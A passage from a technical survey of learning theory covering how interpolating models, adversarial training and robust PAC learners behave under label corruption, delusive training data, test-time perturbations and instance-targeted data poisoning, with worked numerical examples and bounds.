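These results assume that the noise averages zero at every input. The cancellation in step 4 depends on this, and an adversary can prevent it. In the same example, let x be an input's value in the important direction, and suppose the adversary adds ax to every label. The labels are then exactly what they would be if the true coefficient were larger by a. The learner puts 91 per cent of this change into the important direction, which adds about 0.83a² to the squared error, ignoring the shrinkage of the original signal. The average squared change to the labels was a², so 83 per cent of the noise reaches new predictions instead of 1 per cent.

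An adversary who can shift only 50 labels, each by at most Γ, would pick the examples where x is largest in absolute value and shift each label in the direction of x's sign. If x is normally distributed, this adds about 0.011Γ² to the squared error. Fifty shifts with random signs would add about a twentieth as much.

Chinot and Lerasle (2020), in *On the robustness of the minimum ℓ₂ interpolator*, bound the error on new inputs for normally distributed inputs and any noise, including noise that depends on the inputs. Their proof starts from the fact that the learner fits every label, so its predictions on the training inputs differ from the true values by exactly the noise. If ξᵢ is the change to label i, the average squared error on the training inputs is therefore (Σ ξᵢ²)/n. They show that, under conditions on the variances, the error on new inputs is at most the larger of a constant times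 this average and a term that depends on the signal.

Unlike Bartlett and colleagues' bound, this bound does not go to zero as n grows. Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer (2020), in *On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers*, prove that no learner can improve on it in the worst case by more than a constant factor. If the average squared change to the labels may be as large as ε², then for any learner there is a target and a set of changes for which the squared error is at least ε²/16 with probability at least 3/8. The proof again uses two targets that the learner cannot tell apart.

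So interpolation is not much worse than the alternatives against this adversary, but the guarantee depends on the size of the label changes, not their number. If one label in 1,000 moves by 1,000, the average squared change is 1,000 and the guarantee is useless.

Benign overfitting can survive a limited adversary if the classes are easy to separate. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, study inputs that form two clusters, one for each label, centred at μ and −μ. The adversary sets a separate flip probability for every input, with an average of at most η. This is the agnostic noise defined earlier, and η must stay below a small constant. A network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent, then fits all the training labels. On new noisy examples, its error exceeds η by at most

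2exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp))

where p is the number of input dimensions and C is a constant. Its mistakes against the clean labels become rare when n‖μ‖⁴ is much larger than p. Niladri Chatterji and Philip Long had earlier studied linear classifiers in almost the same setting.

This does not contradict the two-target argument, because the inputs alone reveal the two clusters and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which. An adversary would need to flip about half the labels to mislead it. The proof also requires the training inputs to be nearly perpendicular, so that the loss on every example falls at about the same rate and the wrongly labelled ones cannot dominate training. This holds only if p is at least a constant times n² log(n/δ), which is more than 11 million dimensions for 1,000 examples and δ at 1 per cent. The theorem does not cover an adversary who reads the sample first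 or plants new inputs.

### Low dimensions and random networks

Proofs that overfitting is harmful extend from random noise to adversarial corruption more easily than proofs that it is benign, because an adversary who can change enough labels can always imitate random noise. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) proves that overfitting is harmful for smooth functions when the number of input dimensions p is fixed. Smoothness is measured by a Sobolev norm, which is low when a function and its derivatives are small. The learner may return any function that fits the training labels exactly and has a norm within a factor γ of the lowest possible. For a certain range of smoothness, the function's excess error stays above a positive constant however large n becomes.

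1. One way to fit the data is to put a separate bump at each training input. The norm of that function limits how rough the learner's function can be.
2. With high probability, a constant share of the training examples have noisy labels and also lie at least on the order of n^(−1/p) from their nearest neighbour.
3. A function within the limit cannot move away from most of these labels quickly. It stays close to each of them throughout a ball whose radius is of order n^(−1/p), which contains on the order of 1/n of all inputs.
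4. The number of such balls is proportional to n, so together they cover a constant share of the inputs.

The nearest-neighbour rule fails for the same reason, since it has n regions that each hold about 1/n of the inputs. The constant shrinks as γ grows, because a rougher function can fit a wrong label with a narrower spike. Karhadkar and colleagues suggest that, when data are plentiful, better generalisation may require stopping training before the model fits every label.

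Neural networks can produce narrow spikes. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, analyse a learner that draws a network uniformly at random from all those of width W and depth D that fit the training labels. Nobody could run this learner in practice, but it shows how well networks generalise without any help from the training method. The true function is one that a much smaller network, of width w₀ and depth D₀, can approximate closely. The adversary sees the inputs, picks up to m examples and shifts their labels by a bounded amount. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the drawn network misses the true value by more than a small tolerance is at most of order

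W(w₀D + m)D₀/n

up to logarithmic factors. The proof compares volumes in the space of parameters. Any small network that fits the data has a great many large counterparts that compute nearly the same function. With enough data, these greatly outnumber the large networks that fit the training labels but predict badly. To fit the corrupted labels as well, the proof adds narrow spikes to the small network, each covering one corrupted input and almost nothing else. The spikes make the small network bigger, which is where the term with m comes from.

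The bound approaches zero as n grows if the corrupted share m/n shrinks to zero, but if the adversary corrupts a constant share η, the bound for a small network of fixed size cannot fall below about Wη. With W = 100, the bound is uninformative unless η is well below 1 per cent. Madhow and Wang compare this to tempered overfitting, but Wη is only an upper limit on the error, and they do not prove that the error reaches it. The two-target argument gives a lower limit of order η when the possible targets include two functions that differ on a share of about 2η of inputs, by no more than the adversary can shift a label. The error then lies between the two limits. The logarithmic factors also grow with n, so the guarantee holds over a wide range of sample sizes but not as n tends to infinity.

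### Rare examples worth memorising

A learner that memorises no single example avoids any harm from memorising wrong labels, but Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that it can also be less accurate. By his definition, a learner memorises an example to the extent that including it in the training data makes the learner more likely to predict its label. Many kinds of data have a long tail of rare subpopulations, and many of these may appear only once in a sample. A learner cannot tell whether such an example is a mistake or the only available evidence about a group that it will encounter again.

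Suppose that 200 rare senders each send 0.1 per cent of all email, a fifth in total, and that only a sender's own past mail helps to classify their new mail. In a training set of 1,000 emails, about 74 of these senders appear exactly once, and together they will send 7.4 per cent of future mail. A learner that ignores single examples has to guess on that mail, which adds 3.7 percentage points to its error. Memorising those examples avoids these errors if the labels are clean, and adds only about 0.4 points if 5 per cent of labels are wrong at random.

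Feldman's general bound has the same form. The extra error is at least the number of once-seen examples that the learner fails to fit, multiplied by the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appears once in the sample. Here the product is 37 × 0.1 per cent. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the idea on image datasets and found that removing memorised examples lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

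Refusing to memorise does little to limit the worst average error an adversary can cause, and it adds 3.7 points to the error even when nobody attacks. An adversary with 41 flips can reverse the labels of 41 senders who appear once, which adds 4.1 points to the memorising learner's error. But the same 41 flips could instead overturn the majority label of a sender with 80 training emails and 8 per cent of all mail, and both learners are equally vulnerable to that.

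The memorising learner is more exposed if the adversary wants an error on a particular rare sender, because one flipped label is enough. Ignoring single examples blocks that attack but leaves the learner guessing about the sender. Strong regularisation, early stopping and outlier removal can have the same drawback, since they may discard honest rare examples along with planted ones. Accuracy then falls mostly for people in small groups. Feldman used the same argument to explain why training methods that protect privacy by limiting each example's influence reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others.

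## Small changes to every example, in training and at test time

The adversaries in the previous sections usually corrupted a share η of the training examples. Another kind of adversary can reach every example but can move each input only slightly. It may do this to the training data or to the inputs that the finished model receives. Adversarial risk is useful in both cases:

R_r(h) = the probability that h(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ within distance r of x

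Here (x, y) is a new, correctly labelled example. For images, the distance is usually either the largest change to any one pixel or the straight-line distance between the two images' pixel values. A standard test on CIFAR-10 allows every pixel to change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, which a viewer hardly notices.

Ordinary risk is the share of inputs that a rule gets wrong, while adversarial risk also includes every input within r of one it gets wrong. Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a rule is wrong only at ten points, spread well apart. Its ordinary risk is zero. With r = 0.01, each of those points makes an interval of width 0.02 vulnerable, so the adversarial risk is 20 per cent.

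Even the true rule can have positive adversarial risk. If the correct label switches at four places, an adversary who can move each input by up to 0.01 can push 8 per cent of inputs across a switch. The true rule's predictions on these moved inputs count as errors because the definition keeps the label of the original input. That makes sense only if moving an input by r cannot change its correct label.

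### Delusive training data

In a delusive attack, the adversary moves training inputs by at most r and leaves every label correct. Such data are also called "unlearnable", because people could alter their photographs this way before publishing them to make them useless for training. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) tested several such attacks on image networks in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. The simplest gives each class its own faint random pattern and adds it to all of that class's training images. The pattern predicts the label perfectly during training but is missing at test time.

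They propose adversarial training as a defence. For each training input, the learner searches within distance r for the point with the highest loss, then adjusts the model to predict the correct label there. An exact search is too slow, so the learner usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps to raise the loss and moves the input back within r whenever a step takes it outside.

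The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would score 10 per cent. Each pixel could change by 8/255.

| Training data | Standard training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |
| Each image pushed towards a wrong class | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
| Each image pushed further into its own class | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |

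A short proof explains the last column. Let x be a clean input with label y, and let x̂ be its altered copy.

1. The copy x̂ lies within r of x, so x also lies within r of x̂.
2. If h misclassifies x, there is a point within r of x̂ where h does not predict y.
3. Every clean example that h gets wrong therefore corresponds to an altered example that adds to h's adversarial risk.

It follows that

R(h) on clean data ≤ R_r(h) on the altered data

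Tao and colleagues state this for distributions, but the argument works example by example, so it also holds for a finite sample. The clean sample consists of independent draws. For a class of VC dimension d, every hypothesis therefore satisfies, with probability 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ T_r(h) + O(√((d + log(1/δ))/n))

where T_r(h) is the share of altered training examples on which some change of at most r makes h wrong. The learner never sees the clean sample, but it can try to minimise T_r(h). As in the proof for nasty noise, the adversary may read the clean sample first.

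A simple model shows what adversarial training changes. Suppose each input has one strong feature, with mean 1 or −1 depending on the label, and 10,000 weak features, with means of 0.01 or −0.01. Every feature has noise with standard deviation 1. The best rule for clean data uses all the features and misclassifies about 8 per cent of inputs. An adversary who can shift each feature by 0.02 can reverse the relation between every weak feature and the label. The best rule for the altered data gives the weak features weights of the wrong sign, and on clean data it does no better than chance. Adversarial training with r = 0.02 gives the weak features no weight, because a shift of that size can always reverse them. The resulting rule uses only the strong feature and misclassifies about 16 per cent of clean inputs.

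### What the defence has to know

The proof requires a training radius at least as large as the adversary's, and the right measure of distance. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) objects that a learner cannot realistically know which type of change to expect. In practice, an exact radius seems less important than the theorem suggests. Against attacks that could move each example a straight-line distance of up to 0.5, Tao and colleagues got the best results with training radii between about 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the attack. Smaller radii left the model vulnerable, and larger ones slightly reduced accuracy.

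The measure of distance mattered more in another of their experiments. Each image consisted of a handwritten digit above a photograph, and either half was enough to predict the label. Standard training produced a network that relied only on the digit, so its accuracy fell to 49 per cent, about chance, when the digits were random. Adversarial training that allowed every pixel to change by 0.3 raised that accuracy only to 52 per cent. When the training allowed large changes to the digit and none to the photograph, accuracy reached 91 per cent.

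A robust fit must also exist. Any point within r of an altered input lies within 2r of the clean one, so

R_r(h) on the altered data ≤ R_2r(h) on clean data

The guarantee is therefore useful if some rule in the class withstands changes twice as large as the adversary's. Suppose the clean inputs of two classes lie at −1 and 1. If r = 0.4, a threshold at 0 is robust enough. If r = 0.6, the adversary can move the inputs to −0.4 and 0.4. The ranges around them overlap, so no rule can be right throughout both. The bound is then useless, although an ordinary learner that puts its threshold halfway between the classes would still succeed. If r = 1, the adversary can move every input to 0, and no learner can tell the classes apart.

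When the training data were clean, the defence lowered accuracy from 94.6 to 85.2 per cent. Adding clean images to the altered ones also helped in tests on photographs of house numbers, and Tao and colleagues recommend combining the two methods.

### How much data robustness takes

A defence against delusive data only has to achieve low ordinary risk on new examples. If an adversary will alter the test inputs, the learner needs low adversarial risk on new examples, which can take much more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove this for two normally distributed classes.

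For example, suppose an input has p = 10,000 coordinates. Each coordinate is the label, +1 or −1, times a hidden value of ±1, plus noise with standard deviation 5. The learner multiplies one training input by its label and uses the result, w, as its weights. It classifies a new input x by the sign of the weighted sum w·x.

1. For a positive example, this sum averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600. The learner therefore almost never errs on unaltered inputs.
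2. An adversary who can shift every coordinate by 0.25 shifts each one against its weight. The weights are mostly noise and have an average size of about 4.1, so the sum falls by about 10,200. The adversarial risk is about one half.
3. If the learner averages ten training examples, much of the noise in the weights cancels. Their average size falls to about 1.5, and the same attack lowers the sum by only 3,800, which is rarely enough to change the prediction.

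Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow as p^(1/4), a rate at which one example is still enough for ordinary learning. On the order of r²√p examples are then enough for robust learning, and no learner can succeed with fewer than about r²√p/log p.

For the lower bound, suppose the hidden values are random. The adversary estimates them from the learner's training data and subtracts the estimate, multiplied by the sign of the label, from each test input. When n is small, the estimates are small enough for this change to stay within r. The changed input gives the learner no information about the label. The adversary does not need to know which rule the learner chose.

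The form of the data matters too. If each coordinate can only be +1 or −1, a learner can round every altered coordinate back to the nearer value, and one example is again enough. The handwritten digits in MNIST are almost black and white, which may explain why networks reached about 90 per cent accuracy on them under attack in 2018. On CIFAR-10, the best network fitted the training images even under attack but classified only 47 per cent of attacked test images correctly.

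### Leaving the hypothesis class

A finite VC dimension is enough for ordinary learning by ERM. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove that it is not enough for robust learning if the learner must choose a rule from the class. Their construction works as follows, with sizes chosen for illustration.

The example uses 300 points, spaced so that the regions within r of them do not overlap. For every choice of 100 regions, the class contains a rule that labels everything positive except one point in each of those regions. These points are the rule's exceptions, and no two rules share one. The class has VC dimension at most 1 because two exceptions of the same rule always get the same label, and exceptions of different rules are never both negative.

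Now suppose the data are uniform over 200 of the points, all positive. The rule whose exceptions lie in the other 100 regions has an adversarial risk of zero. A learner with 100 examples sees about 79 different points and can avoid rules with exceptions near those. But 121 of the 221 regions it has not seen contain points from the distribution, and it cannot tell which. About 55 of its rule's 100 exceptions will lie in those 121 regions, so its adversarial risk will be about 27 per cent, although its ordinary risk is zero whichever rule it picks.

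A learner with more examples would solve this instance, so Montasser and colleagues combine such constructions for every sample size into a single class. This class still has VC dimension 1, but no learner that must choose its predictor from the class can learn it robustly.

A learner that may choose a rule outside the class can solve this problem easily. As with the ten one-spammer rules earlier, a majority vote of any three different rules removes every exception. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro prove that such learners can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension d, whatever the set of allowed changes, though their method sometimes needs a sample exponential in d.

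In 2026, Montasser (*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*) and Hanneke and Shaeiri (*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*) independently showed that on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for robust learning in the realisable setting, which matches the rate for ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri also match the ordinary rate in the agnostic setting, (d + log(1/δ))/ε².

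Both methods train many rules on random parts of the sample and take a majority vote. Each rule comes from robust ERM, which minimises adversarial training error within the class. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, each part includes every example with probability one half, and the vote covers all possible parts. Their proof for the realisable setting bounds the mistakes on examples left out of the sample:

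1. A rule trained on a part that includes an example is right everywhere within r of it.
2. Suppose the vote without a certain example goes wrong near that example. Then there is a nearby point where at least half of the rules trained without it are wrong.
3. If this happens for q of the n examples, at least one part in 16 produces a rule that is wrong at q/5 or more of these points.
4. A class of VC dimension d allows only about (eq/d)ᵈ patterns of right and wrong answers on q points, where e ≈ 2.718. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from many different parts.
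5. By step 1, every part that produces this pattern must omit all the examples concerned. Only a fraction 2^(−q/5) of the parts do.
6. Steps 4 and 5 are compatible only if q is at most 60d. The average error on a left-out example is therefore at most 60d/n.

This is consistent with the Gaussian case. Linear rules in p dimensions have a VC dimension of about p, so the general guarantee already requires more than √p examples. The Gaussian data are unusual because ordinary learning needs only one example. Robustness can therefore require much more data on a particular distribution without raising the worst-case requirement over all distributions.

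Montasser proves that, for some classes, a learner that relies on a robust ERM routine must run that routine at least 2^(d+1) − 1 times, however much data it has. For linear rules, a number of runs proportional to d is enough.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training, which approximates robust ERM with a single network, generalises much less well than these voting methods do in theory. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that error on attacked test images falls and then rises during training, while error on attacked training images keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, error on attacked test images was lowest soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate.

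| Images | Largest change per pixel | Lowest error under attack | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

These figures come from PGD attacks, so the true adversarial risk may be higher. The lowest errors are also slightly too low, because Rice and colleagues used the test set to choose when to stop training. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched TRADES, a newer method that had seemed clearly better. Larger networks did not prevent robust overfitting. Penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation helped less than early stopping. Only extra unlabelled data gave a further improvement, and its results were unstable.

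This loss of robustness is hard to detect from ordinary accuracy. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined test images on which a network was robust at its best checkpoint but not at the end of training. The final network still classified most of these images correctly when they were unaltered, but small changes could now cause errors. The paper attributes this to the network memorising noise in the training images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that the problem is worse at larger perturbation radii and mild at 2/255, and cites label noise as another proposed cause.

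Robust overfitting is still a problem in 2026. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, judge that the most effective remedy so far is to train on large numbers of synthetic images from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Their CIFAR-10 experiments used 1 to 50 million of these images, and they improved robustness further by also training the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal features. The success of synthetic data fits the view that a shortage of examples limits robust learning. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), earlier work found that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 grows with model and dataset size but levels off near 90 per cent. One reason is that some altered images also fool people, so the original label is no longer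 a fair standard.

A different failure, catastrophic overfitting, affects a faster form of adversarial training that replaces PGD with a single large step. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports an experiment in which accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45 to 0.5 per cent in one pass through the data. The network still resisted the single-step attack used in training, and its accuracy on clean images rose. Developers therefore have to test with a stronger attack than the one they train with.

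### Wrong labels that matter only under attack

A model that fits every training label, including the wrong ones, can still have low error on unperturbed test inputs, as in benign overfitting. But it is wrong at every mislabelled training input, and an adversary can move nearby test inputs to those points. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that under certain conditions on the data, this makes every such model vulnerable to adversarial changes. In their experiments on MNIST, networks trained to fit more label noise had higher adversarial error.

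For example, suppose 1,000 training inputs lie at random between 0 and 1, and 5 per cent of the labels are wrong. A learner can fit the 50 wrong labels with spikes so narrow that its ordinary risk is almost zero. With r = 0.01, each spike makes inputs vulnerable across an interval of width 0.02. If the wrong labels are random, these intervals overlap and cover about 63 per cent of inputs. An adversary who chooses which labels to flip can space them evenly and make nearly all inputs vulnerable. The earlier classifier with 100 cells is unaffected by most random flips, and its adversarial risk stays near the true rule's 8 per cent.

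More data makes the interpolating learner worse. With 10,000 examples, 500 have wrong labels, and almost every input lies within 0.01 of one of those 500, even if the labels are flipped at random.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, extend this to any distribution on a bounded region. Let N be the number of balls of radius r/2 needed to cover the region. If labels flip at random with probability η and

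n ≥ (8N/η) log(2N/δ)

then with probability 1 − δ every interpolating classifier has an adversarial risk of at least one quarter. The proof finds balls that hold enough of the distribution and shows that each is likely to contain a wrong label. In the one-dimensional example N is 100, and the theorem asks for about 158,000 examples at δ = 1 per cent. The direct calculation gave a much higher risk with only 1,000, because it used the fact that the inputs are evenly spread.

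Paleka and Sanyal also prove that random label flips do nearly as much harm as the worst choice of flips at the same rate, if the sample and the radius are slightly larger. For average error, by contrast, an adversary can do much more harm than random flips. When a model interpolates its training data, every wrong label creates a vulnerable region wherever it falls, so an adversary can do more harm than random flips only by choosing labels whose regions don't overlap.

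The theorem explains little about images, because N grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Even for MNIST the required sample size has hundreds of digits, yet networks trained on 50,000 noisy images are already vulnerable. Paleka and Sanyal show that a better general theorem is impossible by constructing a distribution on which a model can interpolate exponentially many examples and still be robust. They conclude that the vulnerability must come from the kinds of functions that networks tend to learn. In their tests, human labelling mistakes did less harm than random label flips at the same rate.

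Adversarial training avoids some of this harm. If a mislabelled input lies within 2r of a correctly labelled one from the class it resembles, no rule can be robust on both, so the learner has to give up one of them. Sanyal and colleagues inspected the training errors of adversarially trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that some were on mislabelled images and others were on unusual images with correct labels. Failing to learn the unusual images accounts for part of the loss in ordinary accuracy, as one would expect from Feldman's argument about rare examples.

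### Interpolation in regression

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove limits on the accuracy of every method that predicts a number and interpolates, meaning that it fits the training data exactly. They assume that the true function is smooth and that the training labels contain normally distributed noise. They define adversarial risk as the largest squared error within distance r of a new input, averaged over new inputs. Some interpolating methods achieve the best possible rate for ordinary squared error, but all of them have an additional error under attack.

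The expected number of training inputs within r of a new input is of order nrᵖ. An interpolating method returns the noisy label at each of these training inputs, so the adversary can move the new input to the one whose label has the largest noise.

- If nrᵖ goes to zero, the additional error is of order nrᵖ.
- If nrᵖ stays above a positive constant, the error no longer goes to zero as n grows.
- If nrᵖ exceeds a certain multiple of log n, the error grows like log(nrᵖ), without limit. Always predicting zero would eventually be better.

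Peng and Yang call the growth with n the curse of sample size. In one of their simulations with r = 0.1, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 examples reduced the error of a smoothing method from 0.19 to 0.12 but raised that of a related interpolating method from 1.23 to 2.25. The additional error disappears if the method is allowed to miss each training label by a margin of order √(log n).

Networks showed a similar pattern when trained on real data to predict cars' fuel consumption from weight and horsepower. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the training data, ordinary squared error rose by 14 per cent, while error under attack more than doubled. Peng and Yang conclude that no change of architecture can make an interpolating network optimally robust. Their conclusion depends on the labels being noisy and the network fitting them almost exactly.

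More input dimensions can help, because they leave more room between training examples. With n examples in p dimensions, the radius at which the error stops going to zero is of order n^(−1/p). Ignoring constants, for a million examples that is 0.001 in two dimensions and about 0.5 in twenty.

### When adversarial training overfits benignly

In very high dimensions, a model can fit the training data robustly and still have low adversarial risk. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* for a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each. In their model of the data, one patch contains a signal of length s that determines the label, and the others contain only noise, with standard deviation σ in each of p dimensions.

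The proof requires enough examples for the signal to stand out, which means that n(s/σ)²/p must exceed a constant. It also limits r. At small radii, adversarial training proceeds much like ordinary training. At radii closer to s, the attack prevents the network from learning where to look, and it behaves like a linear model. That model can still succeed, but it needs more data or a stronger signal. In both cases the adversarial risk is at most

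exp(−C(s/σ)²(1 − r/s)²)

where C is a constant. If this bound is e^(−20) without an attack, it is e^(−5), or 0.7 per cent, when r is half of s. As r approaches s, it ceases to say anything.

Up to logarithmic factors, the theorem also requires p to be at least of order n⁴. For 1,000 examples, that is a trillion dimensions, far more than any image has. Zhang and colleagues report experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet that agree with the predicted pattern, but the proof does not cover datasets of these sizes.

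This result is compatible with the limits on interpolation because the labels in their model are all correct, so the noise the network memorises is in the inputs. Zhang and colleagues cite 2024 work on linear regression with substantial label noise, in which fitting that noise made predictions more sensitive to small changes and raised adversarial risk.

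## Attacks aimed at one test point

Adversarial training prepares a model for test inputs that an adversary has altered. Other adversaries cannot alter the test input but know what it will be. A loan applicant, for example, knows the application that a bank's model will evaluate and may be able to corrupt part of the bank's training data.

### Choosing the corruption after seeing the test point

Instance-targeted poisoning is a game with five steps:

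1. The adversary picks a distribution D of labelled examples.
2. The n training examples and one test example (x, y) are independent draws from D.
3. The adversary sees all of them and replaces up to ηn training examples with anything it likes.
4. The learner trains on the corrupted sample without knowing x.
5. The adversary wins if the resulting hypothesis gives x the wrong label.

The learner's error in this game is the probability that the adversary can win. Under nasty noise, the adversary must choose one corrupted sample for all future test points. The hypothesis then does not depend on the test point, so the probability of an error there equals the hypothesis's risk, which is at most about 2η for ERM. In the targeted game, the adversary chooses the corruptions based on the test point x. The hypothesis's risk is still at most about 2η, but the few inputs it gets wrong can include x every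 time.

Suppose that 100 senders each send 1 per cent of all mail, and each sends either only spam or only legitimate messages. A filter learns each sender's label by majority vote from 1,000 training emails, about ten per sender, and the adversary may corrupt ten of them. A nasty adversary can tie the vote for two senders, so the filter misclassifies at most 2 per cent of mail. A targeted adversary sees who sent the test email, then flips about six of that sender's labels, which works for practically every sender. Each of the 100 possible poisoned filters classifies 99 per cent of mail correctly, but the adversary picks the one that misclassifies the test email.

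### How the error grows with complexity

Ji Gao, Amin Karbasi and Mohammad Mahmoody showed in 2021 that learning is still possible under targeted poisoning if η shrinks to zero as the sample grows. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022), Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues showed that for a fixed η in the realisable setting, the best possible learner has an error of order dη. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* proves that the best possible excess error in the agnostic setting is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

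The table compares these rates with the 2η bound on average error when d is 10 and η is 0.001, for instance 100 corrupted examples out of 100,000. The targeted rates omit constants and logarithms.

| Error | Rate | d = 10, η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, realisable | 2η | 0.2% |
| Error on a targeted point, realisable | dη | 1% |
| Excess error on a targeted point, agnostic | √(dη) | 10% |

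The omitted constants are large. In the realisable setting, the proved bounds on the error are dη/32 and 42dη, here 0.03 and 42 per cent. In the agnostic setting, the proved lower bound is √(dη)/36, or about 0.3 per cent. The upper bound is 36√(dη) ln(e/(dη)), which falls below 100 per cent only when dη is less than about four millionths. The rates are therefore a much better guide to how the error grows with d and η than to its size. For example, cutting η a hundredfold reduces dη a hundredfold but √(dη) only tenfold.

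The factor d appears because a targeted adversary can use the same budget against any of d separate parts of the input space. For the lower bound in the realisable setting, suppose there are ten senders, nine of whom each send 0.05 per cent of mail while the tenth sends the rest. Among 100,000 training emails, each small sender has about 50, fewer than the adversary's budget of 100. The adversary can therefore label all of the test sender's emails "spam" or all of them "legitimate". If the learner's prediction is the same either way, it is wrong for one of the two possible true labels. If the predictions differ, the adversary uses whichever labels lead to the wrong prediction. Nothing else in the data reveals the true label, so the learner errs on at least half of the small senders' mail, or about 0.2 per cent of the total. With 100 small senders this would be 2.5 per cent, while 2η would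 still be 0.2 per cent.

For the upper bound, the learner splits its data and takes a vote:

1. It divides the sample into about 7ηn blocks of about 1/(7η) examples. Here that makes 700 blocks of about 143.
2. It trains one hypothesis on each block with a method called the one-inclusion graph algorithm, whose average error on m clean examples is at most d/(m + 1). Each hypothesis therefore has an error of at most about 7dη, or 7 per cent.
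3. The adversary's 100 corruptions reach at most 100 of the 700 blocks. If the vote is wrong at x, more than a sixth of the hypotheses would have been wrong at x even without the attack.
4. Since the average hypothesis is wrong on at most 7dη of inputs, a sixth of them can be wrong together on at most 6 × 7dη = 42dη.

Smaller blocks would make the hypotheses less accurate, while larger blocks would leave fewer votes for the adversary to overturn. More data does not help, because the adversary's budget grows as fast as the number of blocks. The margin of the vote also shows how many corruptions a prediction can withstand. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) go further in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* and guarantee that individual predictions are correct within a given budget.

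The vote may produce a rule outside the class. For linear rules, Hanneke and colleagues also give a learner that always returns a linear rule, but its error bound is of order d³η. They leave open whether such a large increase is necessary.

### The poisoned coin

When no rule is perfect, genuine examples of the same input can have different labels, and a few corruptions can then do more damage than when a perfect rule exists. In the simplest case there is only one possible input, so the learner can learn only from the labels. It sees n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p and must predict one more toss. The adversary chooses p, sees all the tosses, including the one to be predicted, and may change a share η of the training tosses. Without an attack, the best prediction is the more likely side, which is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p).

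Suppose η is 1 per cent, and let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts heads after training on clean tosses with bias p.

1. At a bias of 60 per cent, predicting tails instead of heads raises the error by 20 points. If the learner's excess error on clean data is at most 2.5 points, it predicts tails at most one time in eight, so F(0.6) is at least 7/8. In the same way, F(0.4) is at most 1/8.
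2. Between 40 and 60 per cent, F therefore rises by at least 0.75. If we divide this range into ten steps of 2 points, F rises by at least 0.075 in one of them.
3. The adversary chooses the bias in the middle of that step. If the test toss is heads, it changes some training heads to tails, so that the data look like tosses of a coin with a bias 1 point lower. If the test toss is tails, it makes the bias look 1 point higher.
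4. The learner cannot distinguish these data from clean tosses of the other coin. Its excess error is at least half of 0.075, or about 3.8 points.

So the learner's excess error is at least 2.5 points, either on clean data or under attack. For a general η, the range is 2√η wide and contains 1/√η steps of width 2η, so a shift of η in the bias must change the prediction by an amount of order √η somewhere in the range.

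A learner can spread the swing from tails to heads over a wider range, which gives the adversary less to exploit but causes more mistakes on clean data. The best compromise is a range of order √η, which the learner can achieve by picking about 1/η tosses at random and predicting their majority. With 101 tosses and η at 1 per cent, the excess error is at most about 9 percentage points. Because the tosses are picked at random, on average only one of the 101 is corrupt, and one toss seldom decides the majority.

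### Several coins at once

A class of VC dimension d can label some set of d inputs in every possible way, so each of these inputs can behave like a separate coin. If all d coins are equally common, each has about n/d training tosses. An adversary who uses the whole budget of ηn corruptions on the test coin corrupts a share dη of its tosses. With d = 10 and η = 0.001, that share is 1 per cent, as in the example above. The bound for a single coin then suggests an excess error of order √(dη).

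This reasoning has a gap, because the adversary must fix the biases before anyone draws the sample, and the learner may be able to use the other coins to work out the bias of the test coin. If all ten coins had the same bias, the learner could pool their tosses, and the adversary's corruptions would then make up 0.1 per cent of the relevant data instead of 1 per cent.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* closes the gap by drawing each bias independently at random. The other coins then reveal nothing about the test coin. But the adversary can no longer tune the bias to one learner, so the distribution of biases has to be hard for every learner. At a corruption share of 1 per cent per coin, the following distribution works:

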